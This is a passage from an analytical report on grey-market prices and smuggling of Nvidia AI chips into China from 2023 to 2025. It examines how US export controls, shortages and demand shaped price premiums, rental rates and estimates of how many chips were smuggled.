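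Smaller firms bought from distributors, who charged much more. Wccftech's *NVIDIA AI GPU Demand Blows Up, Chip Prices Increase By 40%* reported in May that A800s and H800s were being offered in China at 40% above list price. In late June the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington might ban the A800 too. Within about two weeks the price of the plug-in version rose from 90,000 to 110,000 yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's A800 Compute GPU Price Jumps 20% on Export Fears*. TMTPost's *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips* quoted one dealer as saying that nobody wanted to sell.

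Lim (2023) reported on 21 July, in *Thriving underground market for high-end chips in China after US export ban*, that a seller with a Shanghai internet address was asking 125,000 yuan for the banned A100 and 108,000 yuan for the legal A800.

| 2023 | Chip | Price per chip | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | A100 | 103,000 yuan ($15,000) | not stated | KOC |
| Spring | A800 | 83,000 yuan ($12,000) | not stated | KOC |
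| June | A100 | 143,000 yuan ($20,000) | small lots, Shenzhen | Ye and colleagues |
| June | A100 | 137,000 yuan ($19,150) | 2–4 cards, Hong Kong | Ye and colleagues |
| Late June | A800 | 90,000 yuan ($12,400) | plug-in card | Tom's Hardware |
| Early July | A800 | 110,000 yuan ($15,200) | plug-in card | Tom's Hardware |
| July | A100 | 125,000 yuan ($17,400) | online listing | Lim |
| July | A800 | 108,000 yuan ($15,000) | online listing | Lim |
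| August | A800 | 72,000 yuan ($10,000) | about 100,000 chips, large firms | Malay Mail |

Lim's two prices come from the same seller on the same day, so differences in tax, timing and dealer's margin largely cancel out. The A100 cost 16% more than the A800. Measured against the A100's usual price of $10,000, or 72,000 yuan, the markup was 53,000 yuan on the A100 and 36,000 yuan on the A800, which was legal to import. About two thirds of the A100's markup therefore had nothing to do with the risk of smuggling. Export policy still contributed to that part, because the ban pushed buyers of A100s towards the A800, and fear of a second ban was raising the A800's price that month.

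The A800 also limited what a grey-market seller could charge for an A100, since a buyer of two to four cards would hardly notice the A800's slower links. Even so, the June price of an A100 was 143,000 yuan, while an A800 cost about 90,000. Waiting times may explain the gap. *A800 涨价，印证算力持续高景气* (2023), a Chinese brokerage note, reports that delivery of Nvidia's chips had stretched from about one month to three or more, with some new orders not due until December. A seller with an A100 in stock could charge extra for immediate delivery. It is also possible that hardly anyone paid the June price.

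By the end of July, distributors were quoting 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for A800s and H800s, and in some cases 500,000, according to TMTPost. The highest quote, about $70,000, was far more than a second-hand H100 cost on eBay. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs Are Selling for up to $70,000 in China* adds that chips were hard to get even at those prices, so the quotes may reflect the shortage more than what buyers were paying.

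### What analysts concluded

Grunewald and Aird thought that the shortage probably raised prices far more than any premium for smuggling did. They believed that most smuggling in 2023 happened because chips of every kind were scarce, and that there would have been almost none if China had had enough A800s and H800s. Charlie Chai, an analyst in Shanghai whom Ye and colleagues interviewed, also linked the premiums to demand, and expected them to collapse once many of the AI start-ups buying the chips had left the market.

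The study also estimated the cost of smuggling directly, assuming that traders charged only enough to break even. If many shell companies each bought a few chips from distributors, smuggling would add 47% to the cost of an A100 and 14% to the cost of an H100. Both come to a little under $5,000, so most of the smuggling cost is a fixed amount per chip. On these figures, a smuggled A100 would have cost about $14,700, well below the June quotes. However, the estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% range for the added cost of an A100 runs from 0.9% to 3,900%.

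Their table of observed premiums lists 91% for the A100, from the Hong Kong quote, and 140% for the A800, from a $36,500 price that Wccftech reported in May. The 140% is probably a mix-up between chips, because KOC, summarising the same wave of reports, gives $36,500 as the price of the H100 and $12,000 as the price of the A800. At KOC's price, the A800's premium over $10,000 would be about 20%.

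The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* on 24 October 2023, a week after BIS announced the second round of controls. The paper estimated that the number of controlled chips reaching China that year was likely in the hundreds and plausibly in the low thousands. Grunewald co-wrote it, and it summarises and extends the earlier study, so the two estimates are not independent. The earlier study's 95% range was 25 to 5,000.

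Prices played a small part in that judgement. CNAS wrote that they had "risen dramatically", but cited the Wccftech article about lawful A800s and H800s. It used the Reuters investigation only to show that there was an underground market for small quantities, and did not mention the doubled A100 price. It took rising prices and long waits as evidence of strong demand, which made smuggling potentially lucrative. Its estimate of volume was a best guess because little information was available.

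CNAS's forecast that smuggling would grow did not depend on prices either. It expected the performance gap between lawful and banned chips to widen, because the export limits were fixed while Nvidia's chips kept improving. It also expected the worldwide stock of controlled chips to grow, giving smugglers more opportunities, and Chinese demand to rise as AI became more powerful. Its simulations of an organised smuggling effort ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. Smuggling did grow, and by June 2025 CNAS judged in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that it was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly.

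### A buyer who needs thousands

The research firm TrendForce, cited by Ye and colleagues, estimated that a model like those behind ChatGPT would require more than 30,000 A100s. At the Huaqiangbei price, 30,000 of them would have cost 4.3 billion yuan ($600 million), twice the usual $300 million. ByteDance alone had ordered almost 70,000 A800s for about $700 million, so the richest Chinese companies could have afforded to pay double.

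A large laboratory could not have found 30,000 chips on the grey market. The largest lot in the Reuters article was eight chips, and at that size 30,000 chips would have taken 3,750 deals. Even if the grey market had brought in 5,000 chips a year, the top of Grunewald and Aird's range, and sold them all to one laboratory, supplying 30,000 would have taken six years. The sellers also seem to have dealt mostly in plug-in cards, not the eight-chip boards that a large laboratory would want.

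The price of four cards also doesn't show whether four thousand would have cost more or less per card. A company that tried to buy thousands through small traders would soon have used up their surplus stock and driven the price far above double. A company that set up a cloud business in South-East Asia as a front, bought servers in bulk and shipped most of them to China might have paid much less. Grunewald and Aird estimated that this route would add 5.7% to the cost of an A100, because the front's running costs of about $2.4 million a year would be spread over thousands of chips. Fronts on this scale could have operated without changing the price of single cards in Shenzhen. In 2023, though, the largest Chinese companies had little reason to try either route while Nvidia would sell them A800s at about 72,000 yuan each.

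## October 2023 to early 2025: a price spike, then cheap rentals

The October 2023 rule ended those sales within days, because Washington told Nvidia not to wait for the November start date. According to Fortune (2023), Nvidia had by then filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was hurrying to deliver part of the 2024 orders before the deadline. The rule therefore cut off the 2024 chips but did not affect those China had already bought lawfully, including most of the A800s its largest internet companies had ordered for 2023.

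### The price of eight H100s

The H100's price in China rose after the new rule, even though the chip was already banned, probably because buyers had lost access to the H800. A Supermicro server with eight H100s cost as much as 3.2 million yuan (about $444,000) after the rule, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024). An eight-H800 server cost about 2 million yuan ($290,000) at its launch in 2023, according to a Reuters figure cited in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*. While Nvidia's partners were selling H800 servers, few customers had reason to pay 3 million yuan for an H100 server.

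Prices for A800 or H800 servers in the weeks after the rule would show its effect more directly, but the press accounts of that period give prices only for H100 servers. The summer's quotes of 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for a single A800 or H800 are also a poor baseline, because fear of a second ban had already inflated them.

Nvidia's official price for an eight-H100 server was $280,000 to $300,000, so the premium at the peak was 48% to 59%. But many buyers outside China were paying more than the official price. At second-hand prices on eBay in 2023, eight H100s cost $320,000 to $408,000 without the rest of the server, and the premium over that range was 9% to 39%.

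By the end of April 2024 the price of an H100 server had dropped to between 2.7 and 2.8 million yuan on the mainland and about 2.6 million in Hong Kong, according to TrendForce's *Rumored Sharp Drop in H100 Server Black Market Prices in China* (2024), citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News. The Financial Times found a price of about 2.5 million in September. In November, *Shifting Dynamics in AI Computing Power* (Sun, 2024) put it at about 2.3 million, which left resellers little profit.

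| Date | Eight-H100 server in China | In dollars | Above the official price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After October 2023 (peak) | 3.2 million yuan | $444,000 | 48–59% | TrendForce |
| April 2024 | 2.7–2.8 million yuan | $373,000–387,000 | 24–38% | TrendForce |
| April 2024, Hong Kong | 2.6 million yuan | $359,000 | 20–28% | TrendForce |
| September 2024 | 2.5 million yuan | $352,000 | 17–26% | TrendForce |
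| November 2024 | 2.3 million yuan | $318,000 | 6–13% | Sun |

These prices are dealers' quotes collected by different reporters, and none of the reports specifies whether the prices include value-added tax. If the November price included it, the price before tax was about $281,000 and there was no longer a premium.

Most of the premium over the official price came from getting a server out of Nvidia's authorised channels and as far as Hong Kong. Merchants from Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often shipped servers there and then moved them across the border to Shenzhen. In April, a server in Hong Kong already cost at least 20% more than the official price, and moving it to Shenzhen added another 4% to 8%.

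Estimates of the traders' profits differ widely. Sun puts margins above 50% at the peak, but that figure seems to include the whole gap over the official price. Economic Daily News reported that some middlemen made over 10% after paying for logistics and tariffs. At a sale price of 3 million yuan ($417,000), a 10% return implies costs of about $379,000, or $79,000 to $99,000 more than the official price. Traders also had to cover seized shipments and the risk of prosecution from the remaining $38,000, so the average trader may have earned much less.

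### Why the price fell

The April reports attributed the fall to the H200, which Nvidia was about to release. Traders who had hoarded H100s wanted to sell them before the newer chip came out. Washington barred the H200 from China as well, but the explanation makes sense if traders expected to smuggle it in too. H200s did reach China. TrendForce later reported that one buyer there paid 2.45 million yuan ($337,000) for an H200 system in February 2025, slightly less than an H100 server had cost five months earlier.

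Supply was also improving. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China* reports that TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity, which had limited production in 2023, so Nvidia could make more H100s. By autumn some customers were waiting for Blackwell, which was expected to make computing cheaper.

Ordinary ageing could explain the whole fall. The price dropped 28% in about a year, and ageing would be expected to cut it by 26% to 29% a year, based on how fast Nvidia's chips improve and how fast their rents decline with age. Nvidia's official price stayed near $300,000. If H100 servers were also selling for less outside China by late 2024, the true premium was larger than the table suggests, and it narrowed less.

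Legal chips were getting cheaper in the same months. An eight-chip H20 server was priced at 1.4 million yuan ($194,000) in the Reuters report on the first pre-orders. By May distributors were charging 1.1 to 1.3 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia cuts prices on AI chips for China amid heated domestic competition* (2024), while servers with Huawei's 910B started at 1.3 to 1.5 million. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship close to a million H20s to China in the second half of the year. Companies that bought H20s to run trained models had less need for smuggled H100s.

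### Renting for less than in America

In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that four small Chinese cloud providers were renting out servers with eight A100s for about 43 yuan ($6) an hour, while similar servers from American providers cost about $10. Per chip, that is about 75 cents against $1.25, a 40% discount on a processor that Nvidia had not been allowed to sell in China for two years.

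Chips still cost more to buy in China. Dealers in Huaqiangbei quoted 163,000 to 213,000 yuan ($23,000 to $30,000) for an H100, and online sellers asked 220,000 to 234,000 yuan. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* compares these with Nvidia's price of $20,000 to $23,000, and reports that A100s sold at slight markups on Chinese shopping sites. So the A100 cost slightly more to buy in China but much less to rent, which can happen when a country has more installed machines than customers.

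Alibaba and ByteDance charged $12 to $24 an hour for an A100 server, two to four times as much as the small providers. One of the newspaper's sources said this was because large companies have to think about regulators and avoid smuggled chips, while small providers worry less about where a server came from.

Large companies also had more to lose from using smuggled chips. ByteDance ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, according to an Omdia estimate cited in Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025), and Nvidia would have found it hard to keep supplying a firm that openly ran smuggled servers. A cautious provider could therefore rent out only the A100s it had bought before the ban, while a small one could also rent out chips that the traders smuggled in.

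Compliance better explains who would hold smuggled chips than why prices differed. The American market shows a similar spread in prices without any smuggling. Amazon charged $15 to $32 an hour for such a server, one and a half to three times the $10 in the newspaper's comparison. Large providers everywhere charge for reliability, security and support, and Alibaba and ByteDance told the newspaper that they competed on stability and security. After their usual discounts, Alibaba's and ByteDance's rates were close to Amazon's. The Chinese discount therefore appeared only among small providers, and the evidence for it is four price quotes with unpublished contract terms.

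### Idle data centres

H100 rents in China fell by about half in 2024. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic*, a translation of an October story from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, gives monthly rents of 120,000 to 180,000 yuan early in the year and about 75,000 yuan by October. The article lists these rents as "per card", which must be a mistake, because even the October rent would then be more than $14 an hour for a single H100. If the rents are for a server of eight, the October figure works out at $1.81 per chip per hour.

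MIT Technology Review's account of the idle data centres, which Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* summarised in early 2025, says the rent of an eight-H100 server fell from 180,000 to 75,000 yuan. Both numbers match 36Kr's, but 180,000 is the top of 36Kr's range and 75,000 may well date from October. The fall is 58% from 180,000 yuan and 38% from 120,000, so 36Kr's own summary of about 50% is the safer figure.

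Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023, and at least 150 were reportedly operating by late 2024. Many of the developers had no experience of AI and relied on middlemen who inflated the expected demand. Some wanted only the subsidised land and electricity that came with an AI project, and in some cases sold the electricity back to the grid at a profit. By early 2025 some operators were giving local firms free computing vouchers, and others had shut down because the rent they could earn did not cover electricity and maintenance.

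Demand had also changed. In 2023 dozens of Chinese companies were training their own large models. By October 2024, according to figures Sun cites, regulators had approved 188 models, but only about 10% were still being actively trained, and the developers of nearly half had turned to applications. Running or adapting a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Wang Wei, an executive at the Chinese cloud-software firm ZStack, told Wallstreetcn that dealers had made money on A100s in 2023 but that many cards were still unopened a year later.

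Estimates of how many chips stood idle are unreliable. Sun reports 32% utilisation for the first half of 2024, but bases it on an impossible 1.7 billion installed GPUs. Wallstreetcn quotes an academician, Wu Hequan, as putting the national rate at 30%. The same article reports a rate of 32% to 36% for OpenAI while it was training GPT-4, when its chips were presumably busy around the clock. Utilisation in that sense measures how much of a working chip's capacity a program uses, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 70% of the servers were switched off. The falling rents, vouchers and closures are better evidence of a glut.

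Rents were falling outside China as well. Cheah, the co-founder of an American AI-hosting company, reports in the October 2024 essay *$2 H100s* that H100s rented for $4.70 to more than $8 an hour in 2023, about $2.85 at the start of 2024, and $1 to $2 in short auctions by August. Cheah's explanation resembles the Chinese one. Many start-ups had given up training their own models and were subletting capacity they had reserved on multi-year contracts, while delayed servers from Nvidia's partners were finally arriving.

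Converted to the same unit, Chinese H100 rents fell from between $2.86 and $4.28 early in 2024 to $1.81 in October. They were at or above foreign rents at the start of the year and roughly equal to them by the end. Contract terms differ, so a small gap in either direction would mean little. But most of the fall in Chinese rents also occurred abroad, where export controls played no direct part.

### Does a discount mean that the controls failed?

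Many readers drew that conclusion in September 2024. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* presented the cheap rents alongside the open advertising of banned chips, which it took as a sign of "gaping holes" in the controls. The Financial Times' sources were more careful, suggesting that low prices might point to a robust local supply. But that supply need not have been smuggled, and prices can also fall because customers leave.

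Lawful stock is a particularly good explanation for the A100, because most A100s in China in 2023 had arrived before the ban, and a customer renting one server could just as well use a lawful A800. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) calls American chip controls futile, but it also lists stockpiling before each new restriction among the ways Chinese firms got their chips. Stockpiles limit what controls can achieve in their first years, but they are not evidence that smugglers can get round the controls.

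The H100 is a fairer test, because the ban came before Nvidia had sold any in quantity, so nearly all the H100s in China had to be smuggled. It rented there for about the same as abroad, which is less striking than a 40% discount but much harder to explain without large-scale smuggling. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst in Washington, told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that large H100 operations were under way by early 2024. His *Written Testimony* cites journalists at The Information who interviewed people in eight networks. There was evidence that each network had made H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At the prices in the table, $100 million buys 1,800 to 2,300 chips, so the eight together would have moved at least 14,000 to 18,000. That is several times what CNAS (2023) had thought plausible for all controlled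 chips in 2023.

Since more H100s were arriving while their price fell, supply must have grown faster than demand. The traders had found cheaper routes, or Nvidia's partners abroad had more servers to spare, or both. This is better evidence of evasion of the controls than the rental discount, which concerns a different chip.

Demand was weakening at the same time, and buyers took longer to recover the price of a server. Early in 2024, someone who paid 3 million yuan for an H100 server and rented it out all year for 120,000 to 180,000 yuan a month could recover the price in 1.5 to 2.3 years, after running costs of about 144,000 yuan a year. In October, with a price of about 2.4 million yuan and a rent of 75,000 yuan a month, it took 3.2 years, or almost five if the server stood idle 30% of the time. An industry source told 36Kr that an H100 data centre needed more than five years to break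 even, by which time its chips would be badly out of date.

By the autumn, then, smuggling in another H100 server to rent it out was a bad investment. Some buyers still wanted their own machines, but sellers seem to have been left with a lot of stock. In December 2024 researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock came to about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have advertised the same servers, and some may have had none. Even a fraction of that number would mean smugglers had brought in more H100s than buyers wanted at the going price.

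Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. heise online's *Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from Google and Microsoft* named those two firms among the providers. Renting from them reduced demand for servers in China. The Chinese government was also discouraging the use of foreign chips. Sun quotes an insider as saying that the national planning agency had stopped giving energy quotas to new data centres that bought foreign GPUs. Both would lower rents in China even if no additional chips entered the country.

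The cheap rentals did not help laboratories that wanted to train very large models. By then that took 10,000 or more chips, and many of the early data centres had between a few dozen and a couple of hundred servers. Half-empty sites could therefore push down the rent of a single server without easing the shortage of large clusters. The controls probably contributed to that shortage, but Chinese engineers also blamed speculators who had filled buildings with GPUs without knowing how to network or maintain them, which had nothing to do with the export rules.

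The 2024 discount mostly reflected weak demand in China that year for a small batch of old chips. The A100s stayed in the country, and by 2026, when newer chips had become hard to get, Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reported that A100 servers had tripled in price within months.

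## April to December 2025: the H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement was indefinite, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The H20 was then the most powerful chip Nvidia could legally sell there. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, according to the company filing that TipRanks quotes, so Nvidia could not avoid it with a small redesign, as it had with the A800. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences after all.

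The H20 ban and its reversal are an unusually clean test of how a control affects grey-market prices. The ban removed a lawful chip but did not change the rules on the H100, the H200 and Blackwell, so any effect on their prices should have come through demand. The ban also lasted only three months, whereas ageing and the growth of AI each push prices in one direction for years. Those trends cannot easily explain a price that rises when a lawful substitute disappears and falls when it returns.

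The test still has a flaw, because another change in US policy may have made smuggling easier in the same weeks. In May, BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to many countries that smugglers use as stopovers.

### What the H20 cost

Nvidia made the H20 for China, so it has no American price from which to calculate a price gap. Its Chinese price can only be compared with earlier Chinese prices.

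H20s were in oversupply in the spring of 2024. Potkin (2024), in *Exclusive-Nvidia cuts China prices in Huawei chip fight, sources say*, reported that distributors were selling some for over 10% less than Huawei's 910B. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Potkin that the H20 cost more to make than an H100, because it had more memory, yet sold for half as much. Over six months Reuters found five state-linked buyers interested in the H20 and more than a dozen interested in the 910B. Smuggled H100 servers still sold at a premium that spring, so the surplus of legal but weaker H20s did not satisfy buyers who wanted H100s.

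By early 2025 the surplus had turned into a shortage. In March the server maker H3C warned customers that H20s were running short (Mo, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *Exclusive-China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*). ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year, ahead of a possible ban (Liu, *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*). Analysts cited by Mo and colleagues estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion. At that average price, about $12,000 a chip, the new orders came to about 1.3 million chips.

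The only quotes that span the ban come from TrendForce's *NVIDIA H20 Sales Restart Sparks Buzz* (2025), which cites the Chinese news agency Cailian.

| Date | Eight-H20 server | In dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.4 million yuan | $194,000 | TechPowerUp |
| May 2024 | 1.1–1.3 million yuan | $152,000–179,000 | Potkin |
| Early March 2025 | about 1.25 million yuan | $172,000 | TrendForce |
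| 15 July 2025 | 1.25 million yuan | $174,000 | TrendForce |

The last two rows are for a version with 141 GB of memory per chip, without a network card. The 2024 reports don't give the memory size, so the rise since May 2024 may be partly due to a difference in the product.

On these figures the ban had no effect on the H20's price, which is hard to believe of a rule that stopped deliveries altogether. The likeliest reason is that the March price already included the fear of a ban. Cailian described shortages and price spikes as widespread that month, after a rebound in February, and sellers still called the price high in July. A better baseline would be late 2024, when the price apparently dipped, but Cailian gave no figure for it. (The article dates the dip to late 2023, before the H20 was on sale, which must be a slip.)

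Many buyers went without. NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that H20 revenue fell by $4 billion between the quarter that ended on 27 April and the next one, when the only H20 sales were about $650 million to a customer outside China. The earlier quarter's sales were therefore about $4.6 billion, and about $11 billion of the $16 billion in orders was undelivered. Firms that expect a ban probably order more than they need, so the real shortfall was smaller.

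Some of that demand moved to other chips. *Nvidia's consumer graphics cards see price hikes in China* (Cao, 2025) reports that resellers raised the price of the RTX 5090D, a gaming card Nvidia made for China, by more than 10% in the month after the ban, as AI companies stockpiled it. Chinese AI chips were scarce too, but a product manager quoted in GMT Eight's *H20 Resumes Sales in China* (2025) blamed limited factory capacity and said there had been no surge in orders.

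### A billion dollars of smuggled chips

On 24 July 2025 the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips into China in the three months after the ban. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals. Reuters could not verify the report (Singh, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*). Still, contracts and filings are better evidence than the asking prices behind most earlier accounts.

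The main product was the B200. In July an eight-chip rack cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($418,000 to $488,000), about 50% more than in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. The technology site Notebookcheck reports that the price had been above 4 million yuan ($555,000) in mid-May. If the American price was the same in May, the premium was about 85%. At the July prices, $1 billion would buy roughly 2,000 to 2,400 racks.

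Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui also sold H100s and H200s, but the press accounts of the investigation give prices only for the B200. The most recent earlier quotes are 2.3 million yuan for an H100 server in November 2024 and 2.45 million for an H200 system in February 2025. By July, an H100 or H200 server was worth only 1.3 to 1.5 million yuan at the B200's price per H100-equivalent. Either the prices of older servers had fallen a long way, or people were buying them for reasons other than value for money, such as software already tuned to them.

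The older chips were still in demand abroad but were getting cheaper to rent. Nvidia shipped more H100s and H200s in the quarter to July, while one-year H100 contracts fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The high B200 price in May was therefore probably not part of a worldwide rise in GPU prices.

On paper, smuggled B200s were far better value than lawful H20s. In July, a B200 rack cost about 180,000 yuan per H100-equivalent, and an H20 server about a million. The H20's fast memory accounts for some of the difference. The rest is presumably the extra that large companies, which still avoided smuggled hardware, would pay to stay within the law and keep Nvidia's support. Notebookcheck reported that smuggled chips went mostly to independent data-centre operators, smaller firms, and companies already on US blacklists.

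So the firms that lost the most H20s mostly did not bid for B200s. They could benefit indirectly, because some distributors sold to suppliers of data centres that served Chinese AI groups. But much of the displaced demand never reached the grey market, so grey-market prices understate how much the large companies wanted chips.

### Beijing discourages the H20

The July reversal brought hardly any H20s to China. The US government began reviewing licence applications late that month and issued a few, but by 27 August Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. US officials also expected to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, but had not yet published a regulation to collect it.

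By then Chinese regulators were also discouraging companies from adopting the chip, citing security concerns, according to the news site Quartz. The German broadcaster DW reports that Beijing in effect barred its sale from August, and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later said the company's share of the Chinese AI market had fallen to zero. Potkin's sources had already described a directive in 2024 to buy domestic chips, but two of the three said the pressure had since eased.

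Alibaba and ByteDance were still trying to buy H20s and asking whether their orders were going through, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Cloud Giants Reportedly Pursue NVIDIA's H20 Despite Pressure*. Nvidia had thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of them in the quarter to October if the politics allowed, but it sold about $50 million. NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) attributes the lack of large orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors. At $12,000 a chip, $50 million is about 4,000 H20s, compared with a million in 2024.

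From August, American export controls were no longer the only cause of H20 scarcity in China. A firm without the chips in October might have lacked an American licence, Chinese approval or both. Beijing's discouragement of H20 purchases could have raised or lowered grey-market prices. Some of the firms it steered away from the H20 may have turned to smuggled Blackwell servers. Others probably bought Huawei chips or put off buying, which would have lowered the price of smuggled chips.

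### What the 50% premium implies

If an eight-B200 rack costs $300,000 in America and sells for $450,000 in China, smugglers who lose a tenth of their shipments collect $405,000 on average for each rack they send. After buying the rack, they have $105,000 left for freight, middlemen, the risk of prosecution and profit. The extra cost to Chinese buyers is large, but it did not stop a trade worth at least $1 billion in three months.

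The true cost of evasion was probably lower, for several reasons.

- Tax. Tom's Hardware notes that China lets anyone trade the chips if they pay the taxes. If the quotes include value-added tax at 13%, the premium was about 33%, and the $105,000 shrinks to about $58,000.
- The American benchmark. A 50% premium implies an American price of $280,000 to $327,000, about what Nvidia's partners had charged for an H100 server. That looks cheap for a newer machine. At an American price of $400,000, the premium would have been 5% to 22%.
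- Concentration. One distributor, Gate of the Era, sold several hundred racks for almost $400 million. If it did so within the three months, it may have had up to two fifths of the sales that the newspaper documented, and a seller of that size could probably charge a margin above cost.

H100 server prices in China peaked at 48% to 59% above the official price after the October 2023 rule. Within three months of the H20 ban, traders were selling a newer and much faster generation at a similar or smaller markup. With an elasticity of demand between 0.5 and 1.5, a 50% premium would cut purchases by 18% to 46% among buyers willing to use smuggled chips. The controls may have had a larger effect on firms that refused to buy such chips at any price.

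The episode is a weaker test of the ban than it first appears, because the window was so short. Both B200 prices date from after April. Several distributors began selling the chip to data-centre suppliers only in May, so the price of 4 million yuan may have reflected the chip's first arrivals and had little to do with the loss of the H20. The price then fell by at least 12% to 25% in about ten weeks, but only about nine days of that period came after the reversal. Most of the fall probably came from traders catching up with demand.

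Resellers gave better evidence that the H20 mattered when they told the Financial Times that fewer customers were seeking B200s after Washington promised H20 licences. No licensed H20s had arrived yet, so these buyers were reacting to the news alone and must have seen the two chips as substitutes. Nobody reported how many buyers reacted this way.

| 2025 | Eight-chip server | Price in China | In dollars | US price | Premium |
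|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | B200 | over 4 million yuan | over $555,000 | about $300,000 (implied) | about 85% |
| July | B200 | 3–3.5 million yuan | $418,000–488,000 | about $300,000 (implied) | about 50% |
| Late in the year | B300 | about 4 million yuan | $565,000 | about $500,000 | about 13% |

The last row comes from Reuters' reporting in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. It covers a newer chip, so it does not continue the B200 series, and its American price is quoted directly, while the other two are implied. The 13% premium is no more than Chinese value-added tax would add. Late in 2025, a Chinese buyer willing to go without a warranty was paying little more than an American for Nvidia's newest eight-chip server, although the US had never allowed its sale to China. Smugglers may have been bringing in many of these servers, or Beijing's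 campaign against foreign chips may have reduced the number of buyers, as it would again when the H200 became lawful to export.

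## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

Analysts cannot tell from prices alone how many chips were smuggled, so they base their estimates on court cases, press investigations and online advertisements. The most detailed study, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the total smuggled in two ways, one based on chips that leave the lawful supply chain abroad and the other on chips on sale inside China. Both use a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each uncertain input from a range set by the analyst, calculates a total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals gives the uncertainty interval.

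### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch listed 12 alleged diversion operations from 2024 and 2025, ranging from a college student with six chips to the Supermicro case. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine tenths of the total, and both are uncertain.

In the Supermicro case, a company in South-East Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), but prosecutors specify only $510 million worth that went to China. The indictment alleges that most of the servers ended up there, so Epoch assumed that between half and all of them did. The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch assumed that between none and all of the missing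 50,000 went to China.

Taking the middle of both ranges and counting the ten smaller cases in full gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents that reached China. Epoch also assumed that about 80% of what reporters and prosecutors allege is accurate, which reduces the total to about 150,000. Finally, Epoch divided this total by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has become public.

| Detection rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
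|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch's simulation gave a diversion-side estimate with a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Dividing the detected number by the detection rate nearly reproduces that interval, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. For that rate, Epoch used a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%.

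Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch based its figure partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects the rate to be higher than for some other kinds of smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace the earlier deals. That is reasonable, but such tracing also means a single new case can reveal several years of shipments.

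Most of the chips in Epoch's list arrived, and the authorities or reporters found out later, so a detection rate of 25% does not mean that traders lose a quarter of their shipments. If they did, the $550,000 server in the earlier example would sell for $867,000 in China, a gap of 58%. The Supermicro indictment came in March 2026, ten months after the $510 million worth of servers had gone to China. Late detection adds to a trader's expected penalty but does not increase the share of shipments lost, so smuggling can be fairly easy to discover and still cheap.

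### Counting the sellers

The resale part of the estimate borrows from a method that CNAS used in June 2025 to estimate smuggling in 2024. CNAS multiplied the number of vendors selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each sold. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors advertising online and spoken to 25 of them. CNAS assumed the true number of vendors could be half or double the number the Journal found, and set a range of 38 to 150. It assumed each vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

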